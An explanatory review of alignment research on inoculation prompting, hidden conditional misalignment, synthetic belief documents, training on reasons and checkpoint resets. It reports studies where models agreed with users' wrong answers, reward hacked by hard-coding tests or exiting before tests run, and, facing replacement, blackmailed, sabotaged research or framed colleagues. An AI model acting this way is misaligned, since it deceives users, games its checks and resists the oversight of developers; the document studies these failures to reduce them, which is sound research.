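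The method can settle an ambiguity even when no training example distinguishes between the possible interpretations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was always right, so "check the answer" and "agree with the user" both fitted every example, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. When the training prompts told the model to behave as if the user's answer was correct, it agreed with wrong answers less often after training, but did slightly worse at maths on that task.

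Wichers and colleagues also trained a model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It presumably learned useful things from the bad programs, such as how to format code, without learning to cheat. In all four of their settings, inoculation did better than training the model normally and then warning it against the bad behaviour once it was in use.

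Developers can choose an inoculation prompt by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between the strength of this effect and the prompt's success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, so the check could not help developers choose between them. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary tests in two settings suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

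The main limit is that developers must know what to inoculate against. Someone who has never considered that a model might learn "agree with the user" instead of the intended task won't write an instruction about it. Knowing to move the coin requires the same foresight, though writing a sentence takes much less work than producing new training cases.

### Where the behaviour returns

After inoculation, the unwanted behaviour can still appear when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues began with a related dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the same questions came in a prompt about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even though the prompt said that the answer contained no intentional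 errors. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect under the same prompt.

Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction also gave misaligned answers when a prompt told them to be maximally truth-seeking, although the same prompt did not have this effect on the original model. In another test, training data matching Hitler's biography made GPT-4.1 give its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a formatting cue was present. An inoculation instruction about playing unexpected characters nearly eliminated this in most training runs, but when the researchers also used that instruction in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, the problem was much smaller, because only close copies of that prompt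 revived the persona.

The model behaves as if it had learned an exception for prompts that look like the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that protected best during training were also the strongest triggers afterwards.

Training caused less misalignment when the data was closer to what the model would have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully, then trained it on wrong answers under that instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers, 11.6 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the original instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent when Qwen3-32B had written them. The standard questions weren't trivia, so the model wasn't just following the instruction. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers also removed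 the misalignment under similar and opposite instructions. Using the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

Misalignment also fell when the training answers included written reasoning, which often mentioned that the user wanted a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the original instruction was 3.1 per cent with reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in the earlier experiment without it. Most of that fall may have had a cause other than the reasoning text, because the rate was already 6.3 per cent when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning before training.

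These differences may explain why inoculation has done well in practice. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning where the model wrote its own answers and reasoned before each one. The tests that measured this reduction didn't include the inoculation prompt, so they don't rule out a hidden exception. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

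### Teaching the new reading as a belief

An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout the relevant training. It would be more convenient to convince the model in advance, so that it drew the right lesson from any later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tried this with reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run.

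Researchers wrote about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and told it about ways to cheat. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model, with and without an inoculation prompt saying that cheating was acceptable.

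The documents seemed to change how the model viewed reward hacking. It described the practice favourably, defended this view in debates, applied it to related questions and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. It still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning. The researchers combined ten measures of bad behaviour, including blackmail and framing a colleague, into one score. The documents apparently made this behaviour worse, since the four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the five runs without any remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the inoculation prompt cheated just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

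The two remedies contained much the same message, so the message wasn't the problem. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, and that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. To check that documents could influence later learning at all, they wrote a second set linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. The original model didn't strongly associate the two. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often.

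This is good evidence that a model can express a belief without using it to interpret later training. It's weaker evidence that documents can't change how a model interprets training, because the experiment used one model, one set of problems, and far less text than pretraining involves. More specific documents might work better. The documents had already raised misalignment on one of the tests before any reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the link they were meant to break.

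Jose and Stastny report a related result from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Training on documents about well-behaved AI improved scores in settings similar to those in the documents, but the benefit often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

### Training on reasons

Documents and examples have worked better when they explain why a behaviour is right and when later training is consistent with them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with correcting behaviour directly. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague, it did so 22 per cent of the time.

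The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations about as close to the test as possible, but misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and why it was declining. Training on those reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

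A third dataset worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although it was much less like the test. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes and explains how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so the topic of the conversations alone had little effect. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

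The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on situations like those in the test. This training mostly fixed the case developers were measuring. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

The reasons a model is given can also determine which lesson it draws from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents before fine-tuning. One set of documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other by their connection with America. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while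 the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

They used the same procedure to reduce misbehaviour in AI agents that discover they may be replaced. The documents explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The table compares examples of good behaviour with methods that put more weight on explanation.

| Study | Model | Before | Examples of good behaviour | With more explanation |
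|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

In the two Qwen rows, the examples already included written reasoning, and the last column shows the results of combining fine-tuning with the documents. Neither the documents alone nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on examples with reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Enough local examples can therefore sometimes work as well as adding the documents, at least on this test. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of 10 to 60.

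Li and colleagues also compared adding reasons to a set of five rules with adding an equally long list of subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing the model from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this misuse fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with reasons and to 12 per cent with subrules.

The effects of rewarding good behaviour can also generalise without a separate stage of explanation. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including ones for deception and reward hacking, even when the training covered only one domain. This is evidence against the idea that the effects of feedback on outputs always stay local. But the tasks tested the traits under pressure or competing incentives,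 so they were more varied than repeated corrections of one mistake.

The benefits that Kutasov and colleagues found lasted through further reinforcement learning, whereas the documents in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* failed at that stage. One difference is that Kutasov and colleagues' later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with what the model had already learned, while Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

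### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can also return to a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared and train again with better data. This removes the fault completely, which later corrections may not. GPT-4o still gave a few misaligned answers after training on 10,000 examples of good chat, and it would have given none if the developers had gone back to the version from before it was trained on insecure code.

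If a fault persists once it has appeared, a developer with 64 checkpoints can find where it began in about six tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half of those that remain. But this only works if the tests detect the fault, and conditional misalignment can go undetected without the right prompt.

Resetting a model to an earlier checkpoint discards all the training since then. If a fault appears on day 70 of a 100-day run, the developer has to repeat about 30 days, but if it appears on day 5, the developer has to repeat almost everything. The model also loses the useful skills it learned after the checkpoint until training restores them. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples to reverse most of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. When a small remaining fault would do little harm, it is sensible to try correction first and reset only as a last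 resort.

Repeating the same training also tends to produce the same fault. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, misalignment rose as models began to cheat, so a checkpoint from just before then would have behaved much better. But the developer would still have to fix the tests or add an inoculation prompt before resuming training from it.

If a fault comes from pretraining, resetting the model to the start of fine-tuning leaves its source in place. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came mainly from pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so they think the model fell back on those stories in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a threat of shutdown. In one test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that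 models tend to return to habits from pretraining even after further training. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail in their tests from 65 to 19 per cent by training the model on documents about the constitution and invented stories about AIs that behave well.

The document-based methods have a similar drawback. Li and colleagues apply theirs between pretraining and fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to use it as designed on a finished model has to repeat the fine-tuning.

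### How far the comparison with teaching goes

Several of these results resemble findings about students. Telling students that an answer is wrong works better if they also get an alternative and a reason for it. Students can repeat an idea, and even argue for it, without using it to interpret what they meet next. An old idea can also return in a setting like the one where they learned it.

Developers, however, have options that teachers lack. Jose and Stastny could train copies of the same model in different ways and compare the results, so prior knowledge or motivation couldn't explain the difference. Developers can also undo failed training by resetting the model, and they can examine its internal activity, though they can't yet tell directly from that activity how the model understands a task.

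Training also differs from persuasion. A pupil who reads a refutation text can compare the two ideas, look for a flaw and decide that the author is wrong. Fine-tuning on a text adjusts a model's weights to make that text more likely, whether or not the argument is any good. This is why an instruction to be evil during training can make a model better behaved, though it would be a strange thing to tell a child. Kutasov and colleagues report that good answers reduced misbehaviour more when the training prompt had told the model to be ruthless, presumably because a good answer was then more surprising.

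The closest human comparison may be acting. A child who bullies others in a school play does so because the role calls for it, so the bullying isn't evidence of the child's character. An inoculation prompt gives a similar reason for the behavior in the model's training data. But the child knows when the play is over, while the model can only go by the wording of the prompt. A later prompt that shares a few words with the old instruction is sometimes enough to bring the behavior back.
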